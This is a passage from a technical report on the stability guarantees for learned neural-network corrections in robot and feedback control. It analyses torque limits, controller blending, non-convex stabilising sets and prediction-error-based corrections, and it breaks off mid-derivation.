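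| Tracking error \|x\| | Limit from the proof (N·m) | Limit in use (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| 0.79 | 2.97 | 3.0 |

The relaxed limit has a certified envelope too, but a larger one. Their formula for its radius is

r′ = √(r² + γ₀ρ_max/c_x)

where ρ_max is the ceiling. With their constants this is √(0.0025 + 2.02 × 3.0/9.65), or about 0.79. This figure is a calculation from the published constants and not a measured error. It is sixteen times the original radius of 0.05.

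If the whole error were in the angle of one joint, an error of 0.05 would be about 3 degrees, which moves the arm by 25 millimetres at half a metre from that joint. An error of 0.79 would be about 45 degrees, or nearly 40 centimetres at the same distance. With the correction switched on, Kim and colleagues measured average gripper errors of 19 to 23 millimetres on the real arm, though the comparison is rough because |x| also includes speed errors. The envelope of 0.79 is about eight times the transient error of 0.1 that they call representative. However, under strong disturbances in one of their simulated tests, the arm got more than halfway to the edge of the envelope, because the limit reached its ceiling, which by their formula requires an error of at least 0.43.

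The factor 3.5 does not appear in the formula for the envelope, so any factor above one would give the same 0.79. If a harmful correction raises the error slightly, the limit on the correction rises too, which lets the correction push harder and raise the error further. The controller's pull grows fast enough to prevent this when the factor is exactly one, but not when it is higher, and the proof then cannot rule out growth until the ceiling stops it. With a factor of 3.5 and no outside disturbance, the inequality allows such growth from an error of about 0.06 upwards. The ceiling therefore determines the whole certificate once the factor exceeds one.

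The envelope grows roughly with the square root of the ceiling, so cutting the ceiling to a quarter, 0.75 N·m, only halves the envelope, to 0.40. In the one-number loop from the first section, the envelope was proportional to the cap.

Even the 0.79 depends on a condition that the experiments do not meet. The derivation allows c_x r²/γ₀ for disturbances that the observer misses, which is only 0.012 N·m with these constants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a larger disturbance changes the result, and give the settling radius as √(γ₀|d|/c_x), where d is the disturbance left after the correction. For a missed disturbance of 1 N·m, the radius is 0.46 with no correction. A network that removes 79 per cent of the disturbance reduces the radius to 0.21, while one that adds its full 3 N·m in the wrong direction raises it to 0.92. The ceiling looks more defensible given these figures, because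 a good correction halves the radius and the worst one doubles a radius that was already large.

### What the experiments found

To test the limit, Kim and colleagues replaced the trained network with an adversary that always pushed in the same direction as the disturbance, with the largest torque allowed. The error stayed within the theoretical bound when the limit was on, but without it the error grew far larger than the arm's error with no correction.

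Hand-capped corrections usually lack a test like this one, which targets the direction assumed in the proof. But it covers only one adversary, and a correction that times its pushes to the arm's own oscillations might do more damage than one that copies the disturbance. The envelope of 0.79 is also so wide that staying inside it is weak evidence that the constants are right.

They also ran the trained correction against an oscillating disturbance that slowly grew. The relaxed limit widened and narrowed with the error, and always allowed the torque needed to cancel the disturbance. The limit from the proof would have been too small for most of the run.

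The limit also helped training. The reward never collapsed, and the network ended with a higher reward and a smaller compensation error than when it was trained without the limit, where the reward collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover. This agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found for hand-set caps. A further ablation also removed the part of training that teaches the network to recognise which kind of disturbance is acting, and that version performed worst.

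The network trained in simulation ran unchanged on the real arm. The arm traced circles and figure eights under an oscillating disturbance while carrying a 500-gram weight, ten times for each condition.

| Test on the real arm | Observer only | With correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, mean error | 25.7 mm | 18.5 mm | 27.8% |
| Figure of eight, mean error | 27.8 mm | 23.1 mm | 16.7% |
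| Circle on a shaking base, error in the path's shape | 16.1 mm | 10.0 mm | 38.0% |

The standard deviations across the repeated trials were 0.3 mm or less, so the improvements in the first two rows are well beyond chance. For the shaking test, a motor drove the arm's base back and forth along rails at 150 revolutions per minute. The network had not been trained with a moving base, but the shaking produces an oscillating torque at the joints at 2.5 cycles per second, which is at the top of the training range and too fast for the observer to follow. The 38 per cent is a good result under a new cause of disturbance, but the network had trained on similar torques.

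These trials show that a well-trained correction improves tracking on hardware. They provide little evidence about the envelope, because only a bad correction would test it.

### Testing the proof

Kim and colleagues set c_x to the 10th percentile of the recorded pulls and γ₀ to the 90th percentile of the recorded sensitivities. So a tenth of the samples had a pull weaker than c_x, and a tenth had a sensitivity higher than γ₀. The resulting limit is too strict for most states and may be too lax for some. A guarantee for every state would need the smallest pull and the largest sensitivity. If the smallest pull were half of c_x (9.65) and the largest sensitivity were twice γ₀ (2.02), the envelope would double to about 1.6.

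All the samples also come from simulation, because measuring γ₀ requires the true disturbance. Kim and colleagues argue that the constants carry over to the real arm, since they first adjusted the simulated friction, damping and masses until the simulated observer's output matched the real one. That makes the transfer plausible for movements like those in the calibration, but they didn't measure either constant on the hardware.

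The proof also holds only in a region around the reference where its assumptions are true. The paper assumes that such a region exists, away from the poses in which the arm loses the ability to move in some direction, and describes computing it as intractable for six joints. The region plausibly contains errors up to 0.05. After the limit is relaxed, however, it must contain errors up to 0.79 for the certificate to apply, and nobody has checked that it does.

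The cost function is another problem. The proof needs the cost of a single step to be at least c_x|x|², where x covers all six joints. Kim and colleagues state that this holds by construction, but the published cost penalises only the gripper's three-coordinate position error, along with speed and torque. A six-joint arm can reach the same point with many different combinations of joint angles, so it can have large joint errors and no position error. The penalties on speed and torque don't single out the right combination either. The proof also needs V to be zero under perfect tracking, but the published cost is positive there because moving the arm and holding it up both incur penalties.

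Kuntz and Rawlings give the usual conditions that guarantee a predictive controller's optimal cost will fall. One concerns the final cost, the penalty on the state at the end of each plan. Near the target, some control law must be able to reduce the final cost at every step by at least the ordinary cost of that step. In the arm's controller, the final cost is five times the ordinary one. Suppose the arm is at rest with its gripper slightly off target. In the controller's model, a torque changes the speeds first and the angles only one step later. The gripper has not moved after one step, so the final cost has not fallen and the condition fails.

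This does not make the arm unstable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A controller that plans far enough ahead can be stable without meeting it, and the falls in V that Kim and colleagues recorded suggest that theirs usually is. But the claim that V always falls then rests on the 10th percentile of those recordings rather than on a proof.

The assumption that V changes smoothly also matters. Kuntz and Rawlings recall earlier examples of predictive controllers that are stable on their own model but not robust to disturbances, and in those examples the optimal cost jumps between neighbouring states. In an example of their own, the state is a single number and the controller's model is wrong about how strongly its action affects the state, yet the loop still settles at the target for any true strength between zero and 3.3 times the assumed one. Above that,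 the state stays bounded but doesn't settle. Predictive controllers can be much more robust than a general bound suggests, but each one needs its own analysis.

The derivation also computes the next error by adding the disturbance to the undisturbed next error, which is invalid because their dimensions differ. The error has twelve components, in radians and radians per second, while the disturbance is six torques. How much a torque changes the joint speeds depends on the time step and the arm's inertia. This mistake can be repaired because the measured γ₀ is a ratio of cost to torque, so it already includes the conversion. But the arm's inertia changes with its pose and payload, and a single γ₀ has to cover both a stretched-out arm holding 3 kg and a folded, empty one.

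The inequality is slightly too weak for the conclusion the paper draws from it. If the disturbance uses its whole reserve and the correction reaches its limit, the inequality shows only that V does not increase, so the error could stay at 0.3 indefinitely. The proof guarantees a strict decrease only if the disturbance stays below its reserve or the designer sets the factor below one.

Even a strict decrease would only bring V below some level, and the set of states below that level is not a ball of radius r. The radii of 0.05 and 0.79 omit the stretch factor that Tsukamoto and colleagues include in their bound.

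### Taking direction into account

Kim and colleagues plan to replace the worst-case direction with an estimate of the disturbance, which their network already produces. The improvement could be large. If the estimate were proven never to be wrong by more than 0.2 N·m, a correction equal to it would leave at most 0.2 N·m uncancelled, and their formula would give a radius of 0.20. But such a bound is hard to prove for a neural network under disturbances that may not have been in its training data.

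Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter uses direction differently. It uses a model of the arm to calculate how each torque would change a learned Lyapunov function. If the function would fall fast enough, the filter leaves the torques unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts the smallest amount needed to make the function fall at the required rate. A large torque that lowers the function fast enough can therefore pass at an error of 0.1, where the other arm's limit allows only 0.04 N·m in any direction.

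This freedom depends on the model. An error in the model can make a harmful torque look harmless, and the proof allows for this error in proportion to how steep the Lyapunov function is. In some states no torque affects the function, so the filter can do nothing and the proof has to assume that the function decreases by itself.

In simulations of a two-joint arm, tracking error dropped by 41 per cent under normal friction and by 24 per cent under heavier friction. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) reports that the filter was active about 70 per cent of the time for arms with many joints, a practical drawback seen in a study with seven joints. When a filter overrides most of a network's output, much of the resulting behaviour comes from the filter, and there is less reason to use the network.

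*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe et al., 2026) limits a correction without calculating a Lyapunov function. The base policy is itself a neural network, frozen after training. The correction learns while the robot is running and is meant to help after a sudden change, such as extra weight or weaker motors. A gate caps the correction's length at ε, keeps its direction roughly in line with the base policy's action, and lets it act only after performance has been poor for some time.

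The stability argument uses only the cap ε on the size of the correction. It rests on the assumption that the robot under its frozen policy is input-to-state stable (ISS) near its normal motion, and stays so after every change considered. A correction no larger than ε can then cause only a bounded deviation. But the function relating ε to the deviation is unspecified, so the argument gives no numerical bound. It also covers only motions that stay in the region where the assumption holds, and whether a given ε keeps the robot there must be shown separately. ISS is a much stronger assumption for a trained network driving a walking robot with a damaged motor than for a conventional arm controller.

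Only experiments support the direction and performance rules. In one simulation, a four-legged robot became 15 per cent heavier mid-run. Jayasinghe and colleagues counted the steps it took to regain half of its lost reward.

| Version | Steps to regain half the loss | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 1,950 | 18,411 |
| Correction with the full gate | 168 | 20,150 |
| Without the direction rule | 3,367 | 19,762 |
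| Without the filter that isolates sudden changes | 1,127 | 19,793 |

Without the direction rule, the correction made recovery slower than no correction at all. Jayasinghe and colleagues conclude that alignment acts as a structural stability constraint. The last column supports a weaker claim, because the unaligned correction still earned more reward than the frozen policy and only 2 per cent less than the full version. The test shows that direction matters a great deal for the speed of recovery, but not that it keeps the robot stable.

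The idea behind the rule is sound, because a correction that works with the controller can stay stable well beyond the small-gain limit. But a walking robot's torques also swing its legs and move it forward, so a correction can agree with them without helping the robot balance.

The benefit also varies with the fault. When the motors dropped to 76 per cent of their strength, the method took 3,962 steps to recover, while the frozen policy had not recovered by the end of the run at 4,500 steps. On two physical robots, a manipulator and a small wheeled vehicle, the method cut recovery time by 19.5 per cent.

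## Blending a trusted controller with a learned one

A residual correction leaves the base policy's own action at full strength. A blend turns the base policy down as it turns the learned controller up:

u = (1 − λ) × base action + λ × learned action

The weight λ sets how much the learned controller influences the action. At λ = 0 the base policy acts alone, and at λ = 1 the learned controller replaces it. The blend (1 − λ) × base + λ × learned equals base + λ × (learned − base), so blending also adds a residual correction to the base action. The size of that correction depends on λ and on the difference between the two controllers' actions.

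In the one-number loop, a blend of two safe controllers is also safe. If the base policy multiplies the error by 0.8 per step and the learned controller by 0.3, every blend multiplies it by something in between, so the error still shrinks. But blending two safe controllers can produce an unsafe one when the state has two numbers.

### Two safe controllers with an unsafe blend

Take a system whose next state is simply the action, x(t+1) = u(t), where x consists of two numbers x₁ and x₂. The base policy is u = F₁x and the learned controller is u = F₂x, with

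F₁ = [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and F₂ = [[0, 0], [4, 0]]

The base policy takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0) in one step and to (0, 0) in the next. The learned controller takes the same state to (0, 4x₁) and then to (0, 0). Each controller therefore removes any error in two steps.

In a blend, the base policy reads x₂ and writes to x₁, while the learned controller reads x₁ and writes to x₂. The error now circulates between x₁ and x₂, and the blend multiplies it by 16λ(1 − λ) every two steps. This factor is above one for λ between about 0.067 and 0.933. At λ = 0.5, the error doubles at each step.

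Suppose an engineer raises λ in stages. The system is stable at 5 per cent authority, unstable at 10 per cent, and stable again at 95 per cent. Testing each controller on its own would not reveal the instability. A short test just inside the unstable range might also miss it, because at λ = 0.07 the error takes 34 steps to double.

The small-gain theorem does detect the problem. The correction λ(F₂ − F₁)x has a gain of 4λ, and the base loop's energy gain from an added disturbance to the state is about 4.24. Their product is below one when λ is below 0.059, which is close to the true limit of 0.067.

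Control theorists describe this failure by calling the set of stabilising controllers non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two members can leave the set. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives an example with three state variables in which an equal blend of two stabilising controllers makes errors grow about 2.2-fold per step. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) proves that the set is convex for continuous-time systems with a single actuator and two state variables, and shows that it can be non-convex for such systems with three.

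A blend of two controllers can also be stable but less robust than either one. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) gives two controllers whose worst-case gains from disturbances are 0.44 and 0.70. Their average is stable, but its gain is 1.66, more than twice that of either controller. Checking only stability would miss this loss of robustness.

A safe route between two controllers often exists even when the straight line between them is unsafe. In *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019) prove that when linear controllers receive the full state, the stabilising ones form a single connected set. In the two-matrix example, one safe route is to fade the base policy out completely before fading the learned controller in. Neither controller acts at the midpoint, which is harmless only because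 this system has no dynamics of its own. If the controllers receive only some measurements, the set can split into separate pieces with no safe route between them.

### No weight is small enough for every learned controller

*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that nearly every linear base policy has the same weakness as the one in the example. The result applies to linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with at least two state variables and a square, invertible B, which means that the actuators can push every state variable independently. For any linear base policy that does not bring every state to zero in one step, and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a linear controller that stabilises the system on its own but makes the blend at that λ unstable.

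The proof constructs the harmful controller. Because B is invertible, Li and colleagues can obtain any closed-loop matrix by choosing the right controller. If all the non-zero entries of a matrix lie on the diagonal or on one side of it, only the diagonal entries determine stability, and the rest can be arbitrarily large. The base policy's matrix usually has a non-zero off-diagonal entry, through which one state variable affects another. Li and colleagues give the second controller's matrix small diagonal entries and one huge entry that acts in the opposite direction. This controller is stable on its own, but in the blend each variable affects the other, and they make the entry large enough that some errors at least double at every step.

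If the base matrix is diagonal with unequal entries, a different construction gives the same result. The exception is a base policy that shrinks errors by the same factor in every direction. It blends safely with any stabilising linear controller, because each eigenvalue of the blend is then an average of two stable eigenvalues. The theorem as worded excludes only the case where that factor is zero, but a lemma in the proof also excludes the nonzero cases.

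The order of the choices matters, since λ is chosen first and the learned controller second. If the adversary replaces the 4 in F₂ with a larger number s, the blend is unstable when 4sλ(1 − λ) exceeds one. The adversary therefore needs s above 25 at λ = 0.01 and above 250 at λ = 0.001. A controller that multiplies errors by 250 before removing them would probably fail any ordinary test. Bu and colleagues show that the stabilising set is open, meaning that every stabilising controller has a neighbourhood of others that also stabilise. So if the learned linear controller is fixed first, some small λ is always safe.

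So λ alone is a poor measure of authority. The product λs is about 0.25 in both of the last two cases, although the weights differ by a factor of ten. A weight of 1 per cent limits a learned controller only if something else limits how far its actions can differ from the base policy's.

### A weight that only falls

Li and colleagues respond by letting λ change during operation. Their system is nonlinear:

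x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + f(x(t), u(t), t)

The engineer knows A and B but not the model mismatch f. The base policy u = −Kx is a linear quadratic regulator, the standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions for the known part of the system. The learned controller is a black box that returns only an action for each state.

The algorithm starts at λ = 1, using only the learned controller. At each step it computes a trial value, roughly a regression coefficient, which is high if the learned controller's departures from the base policy have matched the unmodelled effects observed so far. The new λ is the lower of this trial value and the previous λ minus a fixed step α. If the trial value is zero or negative, or the previous λ is at most α, the new λ is zero. With α = 0.01, the algorithm returns to using only the base policy within about a hundred steps,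 unless the state reaches exactly zero first and λ stops falling.

For the stability proof, let Mρᵗ be a bound on how much of an error the modelled base loop can leave after t steps, with ρ below one. Let ℓ be the largest rate at which f can change with its inputs, and let f be zero at the target. The theorem requires

ℓ < (1 − ρ) / (M(1 + ‖K‖))

where ‖K‖ is the gain of the base policy. This is a small-gain condition on the model mismatch. It contains ‖K‖ because f reacts to the action as well as to the state, so a more forceful controller provokes more of it. For the joints in the earlier table, which all have a loop factor of 0.8, the limit is 0.167 when the joint stays where it is without control and 0.1 when it falls away fast. The base policy of the two-matrix example tolerates only about 0.0125 by this formula, since it multiplies an error by up to four before removing it.

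If the condition holds, the state eventually shrinks to zero exponentially. The learned controller's quality has almost no effect on this conclusion, because the controller has no authority left by then, but it matters a great deal earlier. The bound on the state contains a factor raised to the power of the handover time, and that factor grows with the learned controller's error. If the factor is 1.5 and the handover takes 20 steps, the bound allows the state to grow more than 3,000-fold before it recovers. The condition therefore guarantees stability but not constraint satisfaction, and the risk is highest at the start.

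Li and colleagues also prove that the total cost stays within a fixed multiple of the best achievable cost, provided that f and the learned controller's error are both small.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The base policy used a model whose masses were twice the true values, and four pre-trained reinforcement learning agents served as the learned controller. The agents did better than the base policy when the pole started nearly upright, but two of them became unstable at large starting angles, where the adaptive blend still stabilised the pole. For these experiments, they replaced the fixed step α with an upper limit on how fast λ could fall, so that the base policy would not take over too soon, but the proof relies on the fixed step to bring λ to zero in finite time.

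Their other test used real records from an electric-vehicle charging garage. They trained an agent on sessions from May to August 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic changed when people charged their cars, and measured a reward for energy delivered minus various costs.

| Test period | Learned controller alone | Adaptive blend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7% |
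| February to May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +27% |

The blend earned 7 per cent less while the training data were still representative and 27 per cent more after drivers' habits had shifted. That is a good trade-off for protection against such shifts. But the comparison does not include the base policy on its own, so the gain in 2021 may come more from the base policy taking over than from blending. Li and colleagues also point out that the charging problem can violate their assumption that f is zero at the target, since new cars arrive whatever the controller does. The result is evidence about performance under changed conditions, but the stability theorem does not cover it.

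### Blending within a fixed distance

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the blend but limit the disagreement between the two controllers. Their base policy is an H-infinity controller, designed to minimise the worst-case amplification of disturbances. They treat the learned controller as another disturbance, though one that improves performance. Their formula puts the weight on the base policy, so a weight of 4 in the paper corresponds to an authority of λ = 0.2 for the learned controller in this report.

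The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P comes out of the controller's design. Suppose that the learned and base actions never differ by more than C, and that model errors and nonlinearities never push the state by more than D. Model error can then raise V at a rate of at most 2‖P‖D|x|, and the learned controller adds at most 2λ‖PB‖C|x|. The base policy lowers V at a rate of at least σ|x|², where a larger σ means a more robust controller. The base policy's pull grows with the square of the distance, so it wins everywhere beyond the radius

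r = (2‖P‖D + 2λ‖PB‖C) / σ

The radius grows linearly with the authority λ. It is positive even at λ = 0 because of the model error. In the one-number loop with factor 0.8, the radius is 5(D + λC). With D = 0.02 and C = 0.5, it grows from 0.1 at λ = 0 to 0.6 at λ = 0.2 and 2.6 at λ = 1.

So the envelope grows steadily with authority, and the fixed distance C prevents a sudden loss of stability like the one at λ = 0.067 by capping the correction. In the two-matrix example, an engineer could enforce such a cap by clipping the blended-in correction to a length c. An equal blend would still push small errors outwards, but the state would never end up more than 5c from zero.

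Two details weaken the result slightly. As with the robot arm, the set that the state cannot leave is a level set of V, which can extend beyond r. This level set must also fit inside the region where the base policy stabilises the system and the limits C and D hold. If λ is too large, it does not fit, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on CartPole, with a base policy designed from a model whose masses and lengths were about 60 per cent off. The largest deviation over all training episodes shrank as the base policy's share grew, as the formula predicts. Rewards were highest at an authority of about 0.2. Without a base policy, training was slower and ended with lower and much more variable rewards. The best authority was similar, about 0.17, for a simulated car that had to follow real traffic without wasting fuel. Its base policy was a crude rule that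 switches between fixed levels of acceleration and braking, so the H-infinity theorem does not apply.

The blend also reduces the variance that noisy training causes in the policy. Cheng and colleagues prove that it multiplies this variance by λ², which is a 25-fold reduction at λ = 0.2. However, it also biases the result towards the base policy, which can keep the blend from reaching the best policy however long training lasts.

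They obtained their best racing results, in a car simulator, by varying λ during driving so that the learned controller had more authority where it predicted its own future rewards accurately. Dodeja and colleagues used the base policy's uncertainty in a comparable way. Accurate predictions don't prove stability either, because an agent can correctly predict that it is about to crash.

Li and colleagues object to the assumption of a fixed distance. Far from the target, two policies may behave entirely differently, and they see little benefit in combining policies that are already similar. They are right about distance, because any two different linear controllers disagree in proportion to the size of the state, so no single C covers all states. In the first section's terms, the correction then has a gain, whereas the theorem allows for a cap. A designer can restrict the claim to a bounded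 region, but a larger region needs a larger C, and therefore a larger radius. For an equal blend in the two-matrix example, no region is large enough to contain the resulting radius, which is the correct result.

The objection about similarity is weaker. C must be finite but need not be small, although a large C widens the envelope. Real actuators also limit how much two controllers can differ. Cheng and colleagues restricted the force on the cart to between −10 and 10, so the difference could never exceed 20. But the same restriction limits the base policy's corrective force, so a controller that stabilises the pole near upright may fail at a steep angle.

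### Blending responses to disturbances

A designer can also change what gets blended instead of restricting the weight or the distance. A suitable change of variables can turn a nonconvex set into a convex one, and control theorists have used this method for decades, as Zheng, Pai and Tang (2024) recount in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II*. For linear controllers, Bu and colleagues use a version that combines the controller's matrix with a matrix that certifies its stability. A neural network has no single matrix of this kind, so it needs another description.

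Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), in *Combining Model-based Controller and ML Advice via Convex Reparameterization*, describe controllers by their responses to disturbances. For a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where w is the disturbance, they define the natural state as the state the system would have reached without any control. Given A and B, a computer can calculate it by subtracting each predicted next state from the observed one to obtain w, then adding up the effects of all the disturbances so far. Both controllers compute their actions from the last few natural states rather than from the current state.

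Past actions have no effect on the natural state, so neither controller reacts to the other's actions. This removes the loop through which the error circulated in the two-matrix example. In that example A is zero, so the natural state is the latest disturbance. The base policy becomes u(t) = F₁w(t−1) and the learned controller becomes u(t) = F₂w(t−1). Used alone, each controller acts as it did before. The table shows the size of the state after a single push of size 1 to x₂.

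| Steps after the push | Base alone | Learned alone | Blended actions, λ = 0.5 | Blended responses, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same blended matrix. Blending actions applies it to the state repeatedly, while blending responses applies it once to each disturbance.

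The actual state is the natural state plus a linear function of past actions. If the action is always a weighted average of two controllers' actions, with fixed weights, then the state is the average, with the same weights, of the states the two controllers would have produced separately. An average of two bounded paths is bounded, so the set of stabilising controllers is convex in this description. Shen and colleagues also prove that, when disturbances are bounded, a sufficiently stable nonlinear controller can be described approximately in this way, with an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of past natural states the description uses.

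Their algorithm lets λ rise as well as fall. It simulates where the learned controller would have taken the system on its own. As long as that imagined state stays within a threshold R, the learned controller has full authority. Beyond the threshold, λ is

λ = (R − R_b) / (imagined distance − R_b)

where R_b is the largest distance the base policy allows. With R_b = 2 and R = 12, an imagined distance of 22 gives λ = 0.5 and one of 102 gives λ = 0.1. If the learned controller recovers, so does its authority, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm discards it for good. A learned controller that never crosses the threshold keeps λ = 1 throughout, and the blend then costs no more than the learned controller alone. In a simulation with a learned controller that became unstable periodically, λ fell and rose with its behaviour, and the state stayed within the proved bound.

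These benefits depend on demanding assumptions. The uncontrolled system must be stable, with errors that shrink exponentially. Of the four joints in the earlier table, only the one that drifts back to the target qualifies, and a pole on a cart does not. Both controllers' actions must also have a maximum size.

Together, these assumptions already keep the state bounded, because limited actions cannot push a system that is stable by itself infinitely far, however bad the controller is. Shen and colleagues prove that the state stays within R plus an extra term that accounts for changes in λ over time. That term is at least as large as the greatest displacement that limited actions could cause. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound than its assumptions already imply only if the disturbances alone could carry the uncontrolled system beyond R. The stronger results are the convexity itself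 and the guarantee on cost.

The method also needs an accurate model. If A or B is wrong, the calculated disturbance depends partly on past actions, and the two controllers begin to react to each other again. Shen and colleagues extend their results to systems with a small unknown nonlinearity in the state, but with an added performance loss that accumulates over time. For a system that is unstable without control, a designer can keep a linear stabilising controller running permanently and let the learned part respond only to disturbances. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) develops this arrangement for nonlinear systems, as part of a wider theory of corrections driven by disturbances.

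## Corrections that respond only to prediction errors

Shen and colleagues made blending safer by having both controllers respond to disturbances instead of the state. The same method works for a correction that acts on top of a base policy at full strength. At every step, the controller uses a model of the system to predict the next sensor reading. It passes only the prediction error, the difference between the actual reading and the prediction, to the learned correction. When the reading matches the prediction, the correction receives zero.

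In the mid-1970s, Youla and coauthors, and Kučera at about the same time, used this idea to describe all the linear controllers that stabilise a linear system. Engineers now call this description the Youla parameterization, and a closely related scheme is called internal model control. Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, trace the first nonlinear version to Desoer and Liu (1982). They add that the formulas for the nonlinear versions were hard to optimise over and that, as far as they know, these versions never found much use on real systems. Neural networks that are stable by construction have revived these versions.

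### With a perfect model, any finite gain is stable

Add an outside disturbance w to the one-number loop from the first section:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + d(t) + w(t+1)

The model predicts 0.8 x(t) + d(t), so the prediction error is exactly w(t+1). The correction's action d(t) cancels because it appears in both the real state and the prediction.

If the correction is five times the latest prediction error, a single push of size 1 produces the states 1, 5.8, 4.64, 3.71 and so on, decaying toward zero. With an ordinary residual correction d = 5x, which responds to the state, the same push produces 1, 5.8, 33.6, 195 and so on, growing without limit. Both corrections have a gain of 5, which is 25 times the plain small-gain limit of 0.2. A correction of −0.8 times the prediction error is more useful because it brings the state back to zero in one step.

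Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for nonlinear systems in general. Write x, u and w for the whole histories of the state, the correction's action and the disturbance. The system under its base policy is

x = F(x, u) + w

where F computes each new state from earlier states and actions, and the starting state counts as the first disturbance. The proof assumes that the controller knows F exactly and that the base loop is stable, so that a finite u and a finite w always produce a finite x. "Finite" can refer to peak value, energy or several other measures of size. The correction M can be any stable system, meaning that a finite input gives a finite output. It receives

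ŵ = x − F(x, u) = F(x, u) + w − F(x, u) = w

and therefore u = M(w). If w is finite, u is finite because M is stable, and x is then finite because the base loop is stable.

This argument does not use a gain. The signal runs from the disturbance through the correction to the system and never returns to the correction, so there is no loop around the correction to which the small-gain theorem would apply. The base policy and the model have to be trusted together, and the natural measure of authority is the gain of M from prediction errors to actions.

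### Every stable controller has this form

Conversely, for any controller C that keeps the system stable, there is a stable M that reproduces it exactly. Let M be the rule that gives C's action for each history of disturbances. M is stable because C's actions are finite whenever the disturbances are. Under the same disturbances, C and M start from the same state and take the same actions by construction. If their states agree up to some time, their next states agree too, since F and w are the same for both.

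For example, the residual correction d = −0.5x changes the loop factor to 0.3. Rewritten as a response to prediction errors, it multiplies the latest error by −0.5, the one before by −0.15, the one before that by −0.045, and so on. The bad imitator from the first section, d = 0.3x, would need the weights 0.3, 0.33, 0.363, which keep growing forever, so neither its M nor the resulting loop is stable. Training only stable corrections therefore does not rule out any stable controller.

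If the system is unstable without its base policy, Galimberti and colleagues prove the converse only for base policies that are themselves stable. A controller that adds up past errors, as many industrial controllers do, is not stable, because a constant error makes its output grow without limit. Adding any stable correction to such a controller still preserves stability, but the form may no longer cover every controller that keeps the system stable.

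Furieri and colleagues search over stable corrections using a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a neural network with memory. A formula converts the network's trainable parameters into weights that make it stable for any parameter values. Engineers can therefore train it with ordinary gradient descent and stop at any point without losing stability.

The researchers tested the stable correction on two simulated vehicles that had to pass through a gap between obstacles. The base policy pulled each vehicle to its target but did not prevent collisions. When the researchers stopped training after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the planned time, the vehicles still settled at their targets. They also trained a network of almost the same size that read the state directly and had no stability constraint. With that network, the vehicles reached their targets but then moved away. It scored 26.60 on a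 measure based on squared distance from the targets, where lower is better, against 20.94 for the stable correction.

The proof covers each trained correction as long as nobody changes it while the system is running. Switching from one stable correction to another in mid-run can destabilise the loop, as Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, point out. They allow a switch only when the state is small enough:

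(gain of system) × (gain of new correction + 1) × |x| ≤ r

Here r is the budget for that switch, and the designer chooses the budgets so that the whole sequence has finite size in the chosen measure. For example, the budgets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have finite energy. With these budgets, a system gain of 5 and a correction gain of 1, the first switch requires |x| ≤ 0.1 and the tenth requires |x| ≤ 0.01. A correction with a smaller gain can take over at a larger |x|. This result also assumes a perfect model.

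In a network of machines, if each machine's correction uses only that machine's prediction errors, the network stays stable as long as each correction is stable. If the corrections exchange signals, they can form a loop that is unstable even when each correction is stable on its own. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) presents a method for systems in which machines join and leave. It prevents this instability by using local neural networks whose combined gain stays below a set bound for all parameter values. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (Cao and Furieri, 2025) proves that a version built from graph neural networks tolerates changes in the links between machines and in the model's parameters.

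### What model mismatch does to the limit

As with Shen and colleagues' blend, a wrong model lets the correction's actions back into its own input. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, explain this for a quadrotor whose correction they trained in simulation and then flew on hardware. If Δ(x, u) is the difference between the real system and the model, the prediction error becomes

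ŵ = Δ(x, u) + w

Pries and Ryll conclude that the network's sensitivity to its input then needs a bound, and refer to other work for the details.

Furieri and colleagues derive such a bound. Let g_M be the gain of the correction, g_F the gain of the real system under its base policy, and g_Δ the gain of the mismatch. By the definition of gain,

‖ŵ‖ ≤ g_Δ(‖x‖ + ‖u‖) + ‖w‖

‖x‖ ≤ g_F(‖u‖ + ‖w‖)

‖u‖ ≤ g_M‖ŵ‖

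Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives

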